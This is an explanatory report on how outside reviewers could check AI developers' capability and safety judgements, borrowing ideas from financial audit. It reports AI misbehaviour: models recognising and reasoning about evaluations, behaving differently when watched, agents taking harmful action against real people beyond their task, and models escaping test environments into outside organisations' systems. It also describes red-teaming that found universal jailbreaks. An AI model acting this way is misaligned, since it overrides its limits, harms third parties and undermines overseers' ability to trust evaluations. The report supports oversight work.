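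In METR's November results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can do doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new suite has longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for them are estimates.

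### Why a measured capability is usually a floor

When a model solves a task without cheating, the testers know it can do that task, but a failure may only mean that their elicitation was too weak.

METR does its elicitation on a small set of practice tasks, where it chooses the software that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then tests the model on a separate, larger set, so that the score doesn't reflect adjustments that only help on the practice tasks. Afterwards it checks whether the model ran out of tokens. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also supplied a "railfree" version, presumably one without some of the public model's safeguards. This helps because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it.

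A reviewer with a few weeks to test a model is unlikely to find the best way to use it, and users may find a better one after release. Even careful testing therefore often gives only a lower bound on the model's capability.

Suppose a developer measures a success rate of 35%, and a reviewer with better tools honestly measures 48% on the same tasks. An auditor with two equally good estimates might settle on a figure in between. Here, apart from the effect of luck, the higher figure is the better estimate of the model's capability, because the developer's lower score doesn't cast doubt on what the model did for the reviewer. The less flattering result also takes precedence for safeguards, since a safeguard that one team breaks is breakable even if another team fails to break it.

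The lower-bound rule has exceptions. A model can look more capable than it is because of cheating or because test answers leaked into its training data.

Models may also behave differently when they pick up clues that a task is a test. A model might then behave better than in ordinary use, or deliberately do worse at a dangerous skill. In 2026, METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation itself. That doesn't show that the model held back, but it makes a reassuring result less informative.

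METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI could also detect more worrying tendencies. If a later model showed far less misbehaviour, METR might be more concerned, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Reviewers can compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in everyday work inside the company, but only if they have access to the developer's internal systems as well as the model.

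### When the reviewer's range crosses the threshold

In a hypothetical example, a developer's framework sets a capability threshold at a 50% success rate on 100 research tasks. The developer measures 35% and judges the model below the threshold. A reviewer then runs the same tasks. The model solves 30 as intended, fails 40, and gets the right answer to the other 30 through shortcuts the testers had not foreseen.

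Nobody knows how many of those 30 the model could have solved properly. Its success rate is 30% if it could have solved none of them and 60% if it could have solved them all, so that is the reviewer's range. The developer's estimate was 35% because it had accepted five of the shortcuts as legitimate.

An auditor would accept 35% as free of misstatement because it is inside the range. A safety reviewer can't accept the developer's conclusion for that reason, because the developer has to show that the model is below 50% and the evidence allows for anything up to 60%. A manufacturer whose warranty estimate proves too low can record the shortfall as an expense in a later year, but a developer can't undo serious harm that way.

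A better rule is to treat the model as having reached the threshold unless the whole of the reviewer's range is below it. The two rules can disagree in either direction:

| Reviewer's range | Auditor's rule, applied to the developer's 35% | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 45% | Accept | Below the threshold |
| 40% to 48% | Misstated by 5 points | Below the threshold |
| 30% to 60% | Accept | Treat as reached, or test further |
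| 55% to 70% | Misstated by 20 points | Reached |

In the second row, the developer's figure is wrong but its decision is right. The reviewer should report both.

Anthropic followed similar logic when it introduced ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the standard was needed. Under this rule, a wide range counts against the developer, whereas in an audit it gives management more room to choose its estimate. The developer therefore has a reason to give the reviewer the access and time needed to narrow the range.

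In the example, the obvious step is to block the shortcuts and rerun the 30 disputed tasks. If the model solves five of them, its rate is 35%. With a sample of 100 tasks, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 45%, which is still below the threshold. If it solves 12, its rate is 42%, but the true rate could plausibly be 52%, which is above the threshold, so the reviewer needs more tasks.

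Under this rule, a reviewer who did little testing would have a very wide range, and the developer would have to add expensive safeguards because of the reviewer's ignorance. The top of the range therefore needs evidence, just as the low end of the warranty range did. Elicitation may also have been weak, in which case the true top is higher than the reviewer thinks. A developer could allow for this by acting at a lower figure, say 40%.

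Another approach is to weigh the costs of the two mistakes. Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost $50 million, and leaving out necessary ones would cause expected harm of $950 million. The developer should add them once the probability that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 50 ÷ (50 + 950), or 5%. This approach is more precise in principle, but it requires people to agree on the cost of a catastrophe. It also requires a probability, and a range of reasonable values doesn't provide one.

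Anthropic now faces this problem in practice. One of its thresholds is met when its AI capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic shared internal research data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, with METR for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the rate of progress had roughly doubled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, which includes the twofold threshold.

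An auditor would not have objected if Anthropic had put the figure at 1.8, and under the threshold rule Anthropic would then have had to treat the threshold as met. The company said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thought Anthropic had probably crossed it already (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

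Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that material had been redacted, but readers have to trust METR's account of the evidence. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

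### Testing the strength of safeguards

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests both capabilities and safeguards. Its first public report on trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, draws on two years of testing, according to the UK government. To assess capability, AISI compares models with people. It sorts hacking tasks into four levels by the skill and experience a person would need. In biology and chemistry, the report found that the best systems were up to 90% better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments.

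AISI tests safeguards by having specialists try to get past them and measuring how long this takes. The specialists found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, but for certain kinds of request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier.

A success rate is a more familiar measure than effort, but it can mislead. In another invented example, a reviewer makes 300 attempts to get past a developer's filters, and all of them fail. The measured success rate is zero. But if one attempt in 100 succeeded on average, the chance that 300 independent attempts would all fail would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test therefore still allows, at 95% confidence, a true success rate of up to about 1%, which is ten successes in 1,000 attempts. A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of failed attempts:

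| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate still allowed | Successes in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many attempts an attacker can make and how many answers they need. At that rate, an attacker who needs one answer has a 63% chance of getting it in 100 attempts. An attacker who needs 50 answers would have to make about 5,000 attempts, which would give the company more chances to notice.

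The 1% bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real attacks, which is rarely the case. If ten people make 30 attempts each, each person's attempts may all rely on the same few ideas. In the worst case, the test amounts to ten trials instead of 300. If all ten people fail, the success rate among equally skilled people could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

Real attackers also adapt by learning from each refusal, sharing what works and concentrating on the weakest point. The reviewer's 300 attempts sample only methods the reviewer already knew about. Once somebody finds a method that works, the success rate for everybody who copies it may jump from under 1% to a large majority of attempts. The calculation assumes a constant rate, so it can't account for such a jump.

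Measuring the effort an attack takes partly solves the problem, because the testers adapt as they go. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, measures it as the cost to an attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports its July tests of four leading models under identical conditions, which looked for reliable ways to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by more than a hundredfold between models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

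That $14,000 is a minimum only for FAR.AI's methods, and a more skilled attacker might spend less. It is less than a third of the $45,000 that Anthropic offers outsiders for a new universal jailbreak, so some people may be willing to spend much more. An attacker who uses a published jailbreak pays almost nothing, because someone else has already paid to find it.

### Whose tests to use, and what they cost

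A reviewer can run the developer's tests, its own, or both. The developer's tests are ready to use, and the developer's thresholds often refer to them. But a reviewer who relies on them can miss what the developer missed, as can an auditor who keeps management's formula and only changes the failure rate. If the developer tuned the model on similar tasks, good scores may be weak evidence of how well it does other work.

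Independent tests avoid some of those errors but may measure the wrong thing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's tasks with figures from developers' own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while company staff often make vague requests that depend on earlier discussions.

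The relevant test therefore depends on the threshold. Messy internal work is better evidence of whether a model can replace a researcher, while METR's kind of task may be a closer match for an attacker who can easily check whether an attempt worked. The developer's internal figures also make its models look less capable, so a reviewer would want to see how staff chose and scored the tasks.

The research group Epoch AI gave six models real work from its own organisation. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In METR's November tests, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its research. Faisal reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations good enough.

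A reviewer should probably use both the developer's test suite and its own. It could rerun the developer's tests with its own elicitation to check whether the developer tried hard enough, then add tasks the developer has never seen, aimed at abilities the developer's tests leave out. If the two suites give different answers about whether the model has reached a threshold, the reviewer has to find out why. Until it does, the higher honestly obtained result should count.

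METR's 1,000 or so runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails and people have to check suspicious results by hand. METR can't test every model, and in May 2026 its list of recent models without a published time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

Longer tasks take far more work to prepare. If a reviewer wants 30 tasks that each take a person 40 hours, and pays three people to attempt each one, that is 3,600 hours, about two years of one person's work, before any model is tested. Reviewers may have to estimate the human times instead, which adds another assumption. And if time horizons double every 3.6 months, models will reach the limit of a suite that can measure horizons up to four times the current longest in about seven months.

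Computing power is a smaller obstacle if the developer provides it, but the reviewer should agree on the amount with the developer in advance, because too little of it lowers the measured capability.

Some tests are also dangerous to run. AISI disclosed in August 2026 that AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the task they were given. It paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its testing around the start of October, including live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. The agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. Limiting it makes the test safer but may lower the measured capability.

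## How could a reviewer detect bias in a developer's safety judgements?

By testing a model, a reviewer can find out whether one judgement about it was wrong. Bias is a pattern across several judgements, so the reviewer has to compare them and ask whether they lean towards the answer that permits release. The auditor's signs of management bias suggest four that a reviewer could look for, mostly in published documents:

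- The developer changes a threshold, test or definition shortly before a model would have crossed it.
- A result, or a whole category of risk, disappears from one system card to the next.
- The developer keeps resolving doubts in the direction that permits release.
- The developer makes different assumptions in its safety reports and in its statements to customers or investors.

### Thresholds that move as a model approaches

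Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, The Next Web reported. On 26 May the company narrowed it to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team would no longer need to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. Two weeks later it released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two versions places the model below the new threshold, but calls this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which seems to meet the old wording.

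Anthropic said the new wording better matches the threat it is worried about. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the company regards the change as a clarification. There is a good argument for the change, since almost any capable assistant helps a research team significantly. But it apparently changed whether the next model met the threshold, which a clarification normally wouldn't do.

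Anthropic still did much of what crossing the threshold would have required. It added new biology filters to Fable 5 and gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. But it avoided having to measure itself against its own recommendation that models above the threshold have much stronger protection against theft.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of changes since 2023, with reasons for most of them. Fortune (2025), Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported OpenAI's changes. The main ones that could make release easier are:

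| Developer and date | Change | Developer's reason | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Stopped tracking persuasion as a risk; would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one | Future models will need reliable safeguards against severe harm | A day before the release of its o3 model |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders | The main weapons risk is many people using a jailbreak, not a few employees stealing a model | The month it first used ASL-3 |
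| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped its promise to pause on its own if its protections fell short | A lone pause could leave the least careful developers setting the pace | Two weeks after it described a threshold as hard to rule out |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Narrowed its AI research threshold | The threshold should catch the start of dramatic self-improvement | A week before the cut-off date for its August Risk Report |
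| OpenAI, August 2026 | Began rewriting its whole framework | Models were reaching limits written mostly in 2023 | After its model Astra may have reached one of them |

The February 2026 change was the most disputed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Firstpost reported that the company's reasons for the change included "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The same rewrite removed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that ruling out that a model had reached this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

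Invented numbers help illustrate the July change. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, but the tools double that rate, so progress continues at its old pace. AI has doubled the pace from what it would have been, but the threshold is not met because capabilities are advancing no faster than before. Anthropic argued that such a trend would give no reason to expect acceleration. By early November, the company was telling investors that it might soon meet even this narrower threshold.

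Some changes were stricter. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that help state weapons programmes. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion.

A developer may change a safety threshold when a model gets close to it because of bias, or because that is when it learns what is wrong with the threshold, so the timing alone can't show which. A reviewer could learn more by asking the developer to apply both the old and new wording to the model and publish both results, much as an auditor asks how much a change of method altered an estimate. The reviewer could also ask for dated drafts, to see whether staff proposed the change before or after they saw the model's results.

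A reviewer can test some of a developer's stated reasons later. On 5 May 2026, Anthropic moved the deadline for one stage of its security research from 15 May to 30 September. It said that another security goal deserved the resources more and that it expected significant progress on that goal within months. A reviewer could check whether Anthropic made that progress.

### Results that disappear from the next system card

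OpenAI's February 2025 system card for GPT-4.5 rated the model's persuasion risk as medium. The card for o3, two months later, had no persuasion rating because OpenAI had changed its framework. OpenAI had also stopped distinguishing low from medium risk, so outsiders could no longer see a model move from one to the other. But the company began researching whether models can hide their capabilities, evade safeguards or resist being shut down.

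A gap in one system card may be filled for the next model. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* pointed out that the GPT-5.5 system card listed an outside evaluator for every tracked risk except AI self-improvement. METR then tested the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for that capability.

Replacing a test can also hide a trend. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced CoBench, which measures how many of the company's past technical problems a model can diagnose. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company left out problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, already solved reliably. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, and the company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

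Leaving out easy problems keeps a test informative but lowers the score. If Anthropic had removed 80 easy problems from a set of 200, Model 2 would have solved about 75 of the remaining 120. With the 80 easy problems counted as solved, its score would have been about 155 of 200, or 78%. Scores are comparable only when they come from the same set of problems.

The 85% threshold is useful to a reviewer because Anthropic published it before any model reached it. Anthropic had previously stopped relying on another test suite when Claude Opus 4.6 passed the threshold set by that suite's designer. If a later model passes 85% and Anthropic replaces the test again, the second replacement will be much stronger evidence of bias than the first.

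### Which way developers resolve doubts

In five cases from 2025 and 2026, a developer acknowledged real doubt about whether a model had reached a threshold:

| Model and capability | Formal answer | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4: helping novices make weapons | Could not rule it out | Turned on ASL-3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6: replacing an entry-level researcher | Below | Published a sabotage report of the kind required above the threshold |
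| Claude Mythos 5: novel weapons | Below | Added filters and restricted the full version |
| Claude Mythos 5.1: novel weapons | Below, "with some uncertainty" | Kept the filters |
| OpenAI's Astra: hacking | May have reached it | Paused some training and research |

The formal answer was "below the threshold" in three cases, all at Anthropic, and each time the company also took precautions it might have skipped. This fits Mowshowitz's prediction that developers will change or find a way to ignore a threshold when a seemingly harmless model crosses it, and will act as if an obviously risky model had crossed one even if it technically had not. He would rather they honoured thresholds even when it seems unnecessary, because he thinks they will otherwise rationalise ignoring them when they are in a hurry to release.

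The formal answer still matters because a developer can drop a voluntary precaution without breaking its own rules. An auditor who checks only whether the developer followed its framework, which may be all the Illinois law requires, would have no grounds to object.

gentic.news argues that poor measurement itself favours "not crossed", and recommends intermediate warning levels that would tilt the evidence towards caution. Weak tests can therefore produce a lean that nobody intended. To find out whether the developer has added to it, a reviewer should look at how it handles its own evidence. In the Opus 4.6 staff survey, for example, Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied a higher risk.

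### What the company tells other people

A reviewer can compare a developer's safety reports with its advertising, sales presentations and securities filings, just as an auditor checks a failure rate against the repair budget.

Some apparent contradictions have an innocent explanation. Anthropic reported in August that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into its products, and that its research was not yet twice as fast. If writing code used to take 40% of a researcher's time and now took none, research would be about 1.7 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6). If it used to take 60%, research would be 2.5 times as fast. Whether the two statements are consistent therefore depends on how researchers spent their time, and a reviewer could ask for records of that.

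Anthropic's November warning to investors was more alarming than the August report. The company's models had improved in the meantime, so the difference doesn't show that the August estimate was too low. A company also has legal reasons to warn investors about risks and commercial reasons to impress customers, so a reviewer should expect some difference in tone and concentrate on the facts and assumptions behind each document.

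### Should caution count as bias?

Financial auditors treat a lean towards lower profit as bias too. An AI developer has better reasons for caution, since releasing a dangerous model may do far more harm than delaying a safe one. Anthropic acted reasonably in turning on ASL-3 protections when it could not rule out the capability.

A developer can make a cautious decision without slanting its estimate. It could publish its neutral estimate of a model's success rate, say 42%, and then state that it adds safeguards from 40%, below its threshold of 50%. Readers would see both the evidence and the safety margin. If the developer instead reported that the model had reached 50%, they could not tell how much of that figure was safety margin.

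Anthropic's August rating for misalignment risk, the risk that its models would do serious harm by their own actions, combines an estimate of the risk with a margin for uncertainty. After recent incidents, the company raised the rating from "very low" to "low" to reflect its uncertainty, but wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. The risk could now rise while the published rating stays at "low", just as a company can hide a bad year by releasing money it set aside in a good one. The ratings have no numerical definitions, so outsiders can't tell how large the margin is.

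Excessive caution also causes problems. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to a weaker model. And a developer that exaggerates a model's dangers may be advertising the model's power.

Internal records would help a reviewer judge either kind of bias. Anthropic had a Claude model review the August report and published the model's criticisms. According to that review, senior staff had argued both for and against raising the misalignment rating, and one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". However, an outside reviewer should not rely on a company's own model for such a finding.

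### Comparing past judgements with what happened

In a retrospective review, a reviewer would list a developer's past judgements and compare each with what later use, outside tests or incidents showed. Anthropic has published enough judgements for a short list, including the October 2025 rating in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

| Anthropic's judgement | Later evidence | Error |
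|---|---|---|
| May 2025: Opus 4 might help novices make weapons | Nothing decisive | Unknown |
| October 2025: sabotage risk from Opus 4 is very low | No known harm | None found |
| February 2026: weapons risk with safeguards in place is very low | Filters were off on contractors' platforms | Too low; corrected to "low" |
| February 2026: sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low | An early version had entered real systems in January | Possibly too low |
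| June 2026: misalignment risk from Mythos 5 is very low | The model entered real systems during a test | Possibly too low |
| July 2026: the test incidents were mainly operational failures | Closer study found misaligned behaviour | Too lenient; revised in September |

The last three rows concern the same group of incidents. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own security tests, and it found three incidents in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. The Claude models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

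In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Its first search had missed some transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In September it withdrew its first explanation, which had relied too much on the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation. Its new view was that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

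An auditor doesn't hold management responsible for what it could not have known. But the January transcript and the gap in the filters both existed when Anthropic published its February ratings. Anthropic also wrote that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe in Mythos 5. The information about the transcript and the filters was in the company's own records but had not reached the people who made the judgement. That explains the errors without any motive, but a company under commercial pressure may also look less hard for bad news. Anthropic started its search only after a competitor's disclosure.

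Four of the six judgements were or may have been too favourable, and none is known to have been too cautious. But three of the four involve the same incidents, so there are only two independent errors. If errors were equally likely in either direction, both would be too favourable one time in four.

Errors that favour the developer are also much easier to discover, because a safeguard that fails may cause an incident, while nothing happens to reveal that a safeguard was unnecessary. A manufacturer that sets aside too much money for repairs eventually sees the surplus, but Anthropic may never learn whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards.

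Reviewers could partly correct for this by retesting old models with newer tools. If years of better elicitation still could not get Opus 4 to give a novice substantial help, the 2025 judgement was probably too cautious. If a better method showed that Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job, the February judgement was not cautious enough. Auditors do something similar when they compare an old estimate with management's later re-estimate.

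Almost all this evidence comes from Anthropic, because it publishes its corrections. The Next Web noted that no rival had disclosed anything comparable about its own safeguards. Counting published errors would therefore penalise the most open developer. Even Anthropic's record is incomplete. US Representative Casar (2026) complained that the company had not answered when he asked how often its internal models had exceeded their authorised limits in the past year.

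A reviewer would need a much longer record to show bias from the direction of errors alone. Nine favourable errors out of ten independent ones would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. At the 2026 rate of two independent errors a year, collecting ten would take about five years.

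## Where does the comparison with financial audit fail?

An AI developer's track record builds up slowly because few of its safety judgements ever have a clear outcome, whereas a manufacturer learns within a few years what its repairs cost. This is one of seven differences between financial audit and outside review of AI developers. Some are matters of degree, and better rules could fix others, but two rule out a particular audit technique.

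### Developers write their own rules

Auditors ask whether management appropriately applied rules that someone else wrote. In the United States, a private non-profit body writes the accounting rules, and the SEC recognises and oversees them, according to NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), a US government report.

Suppose the manufacturer could write its own rule instead, and chose to record a warranty liability only when it expected more than 5% of its products to fail. If it expected 4% to fail, it would record nothing. The auditor could truthfully confirm that the company had followed its rule, even though the accounts left out $2.0 million of expected repairs. A reviewer is in the same position when an AI developer sets a capability threshold too high.

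The best reply is that accounting rules leave a lot open too. No rule sets the failure rate at 4%, and the auditing profession itself first wrote the American standards on auditing estimates. Common rules for AI could likewise grow out of developers' frameworks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a May version of the state's audit law, would require developers to explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice, and to publicly justify any material change to their framework within 30 days.

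So far there are few standards to incorporate. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that a federal standards institute published in 2023. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that fixed standards could do harm, because they go out of date and multiply. ChatGPT, for example, gained a new underlying model and the ability to read and produce images in less than a year. Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board that keeps revising the standards.

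This difference can therefore be repaired, but nobody has done it yet.

### Nobody has agreed which errors matter

A reviewer of an AI developer has no materiality threshold, but could borrow the idea behind it, that an error matters if it would change somebody's decision. An error would then be material if correcting it changed which safeguards the model needs. If the required safeguards change at a 50% success rate, reporting 48% when the evidence supports 51% would be a material error, but reporting 35% when it supports 44% would not.

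This works for a single threshold but not for adding up errors of different kinds. An auditor can add up shortfalls in dollars, but a reviewer can't add poor elicitation to slow repair of jailbreaks. Small errors can also compound. If a developer multiplies three probabilities to estimate a risk, and each should be 1.2 times as high, the risk is 1.2³, or about 1.73, times the estimate. A reviewer can work this out only if the developer gives numbers rather than ratings such as "very low".

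Underrating a model's danger is also a more serious error than overrating it, because people could die as a result. The developer can allow for this by keeping its estimate neutral and adding a safety margin when it makes its decision.

Safety reviewers can therefore adapt materiality to work for single thresholds. But the asymmetry means they can't use the auditor's rule of accepting any figure inside the range, because they have to look at the dangerous end of the range.

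### A catastrophe that has not happened proves little

If a developer rates the risk of catastrophe as very low and no catastrophe occurs, the rating may have been right, or the developer may have been lucky.

Suppose a developer's models have been in use for a combined 20 years without a catastrophe. If each year is treated as an independent trial, the risk could still be as high as 14% a year, at 95% confidence. Showing that the risk was below 1 in 1,000 a year would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, and by then the early years would provide little evidence about the latest models.

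But many accounting estimates are never tested against an outcome either, so auditors check the assumptions behind them. A reviewer can likewise check a developer's assumptions about the share of dangerous requests that filters block, or the time staff take to fix a jailbreak. Incidents that did no serious harm are also useful evidence. Brundage and colleagues point out that the aviation and nuclear power industries treat near-misses as early warnings.

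Whether a reviewer can check a developer's estimate later depends on what the developer wrote down. Anthropic, for example, published how often it expected a universal jailbreak to be publicly available. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

Because of this difference, outside reviewers cannot use retrospective review to test a developer's overall claim that catastrophe is unlikely. They can still use it to test the assumptions behind that claim, though to a lesser extent than financial auditors can.

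### Models may behave differently when somebody examines them

A ledger contains the same figures whoever opens it, but a model may behave differently if it picks up clues that it is being tested. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 experiment by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab. Its researchers gave models the same tasks and varied only who appeared to be asking. When that person appeared to work at an AI lab, the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length and more critically. The average effects were small, but the behaviour is harder to spot in newer models because they no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person.

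People also behave differently under inspection. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of 205 English hospitals that patients found cleaner during inspection periods. Inspectors can counter this by arriving unannounced, and a reviewer can similarly look at what a model does in everyday use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko he had audited around 30 AI companies, recommends sampling a model when it "doesn't think that you're looking".

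Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Everyday use also contains few serious attempts to build a weapon, so a sample would seldom show whether a model could help with one.

For now this problem is partial, but it has no known fix. If models learned to recognise tests reliably and hid their abilities in them, a reassuring result would be very weak evidence of safety, though a dangerous ability that did appear in a test would still count as evidence of danger.

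### Models change between audits

Financial audits are annual, but Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Developers often change a system without giving reviewers early access. Some providers have switched to a weaker version of a model without notice when their servers were overloaded.

An audit opinion also goes out of date. It covers the accounts at 31 December, and no sensible lender would treat it as a description of the company in July. A reviewer could limit its conclusion in the same way, to a named version of a model with named safeguards, and list the changes that would make it lapse. Brundage and colleagues would match the timing of reviews to the speed of change:

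| What the reviewer examines | When |
|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture and security | Once or twice a year |
| Training runs, releases and serious incidents | Each time one occurs |
| Filters, settings and how people use the model | Continuously, with automated monitoring |

Nobody has agreed how big a change should trigger a new review, so the missing materiality threshold causes trouble here too.

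The cost looks manageable. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a review at their lowest assurance level costs very roughly $300,000 to $600,000. Six a year would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million, less than 1% of revenue for the smallest developer that the Illinois law covers. This difference can be fixed if enough qualified people are available.

### Who pays, who gets access and who is qualified

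Financial auditing has institutions that AI review mostly lacks:

| | Auditors of US listed companies | Reviewers of AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company under audit | Donors, governments and the developers |
| Access | The company must supply the evidence or risk a qualified opinion | Mostly at the developer's discretion; a legal right in Illinois from 2028 |
| Standards for the work | The PCAOB writes them | A few early, voluntary ones |
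| Who checks the reviewers | The PCAOB inspects and can punish them | Nobody |
| Specialists | A large, established profession | Probably a few hundred in January 2026 |

Financial auditing is a poor model for how to pay outside reviewers of AI developers. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen is widely thought to have accepted accounts that overstated Enron's profits partly because it feared losing such a lucrative client.

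In a two-year randomised trial that Raji and colleagues describe, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the inspected firms did. Studies of car emissions tests likewise found that owners stopped using stations that failed their vehicles.

Illinois bars paying auditors by result, which removes the crudest incentive to please the client, but an auditor may still hope for next year's contract. In other fields, regulators start to worry when one client provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm whose only clients were the six companies in the White House accord, paying equal fees, would get about 17% of its fees from each.

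Donors, rather than developers, pay for some AI reviews, but the reviewers still depend on the developer because they may lose access to its next model if they upset it. A developer has even more power over a reviewer when it can veto publication, as Anthropic could with METR's review of Anthropic's automated-research judgement.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or an industry levy could pay instead. A 0.1% levy on a developer with $500 million in revenue would raise $500,000, enough for a basic review. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate findings, but only about losses they might have to cover, and a catastrophe could far exceed any policy. The proposal called for progress on payment by the end of 2026, when the companies in the accord are also due to have hired auditors themselves.

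Closer access can also weaken independence. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with similar access to the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Chiodo agreed that auditors need access to people, saying that a million documents are as useless as none. But he expected embedded auditors to befriend staff and find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

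A study of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers found that auditors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. But auditors also learn about a business by returning to it. As a compromise, American rules require the lead partner on an audit to rotate, though Raji and colleagues found mixed evidence that rotation helps.

The shortage of qualified people will take longest to fix. In January 2026, METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK's AISI had more than 100 technical staff. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. Many of the qualified people own shares in the companies they would examine, so Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly and require everyone else to disclose theirs.

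Legal liability gives financial auditors a reason to be careful, but one lawsuit could ruin a small non-profit that reviews AI models. Reviewers might then refuse to assess the riskiest models. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting reviewers who follow best practice from liability, without leaving a gap in which neither the developer nor the reviewer is liable.

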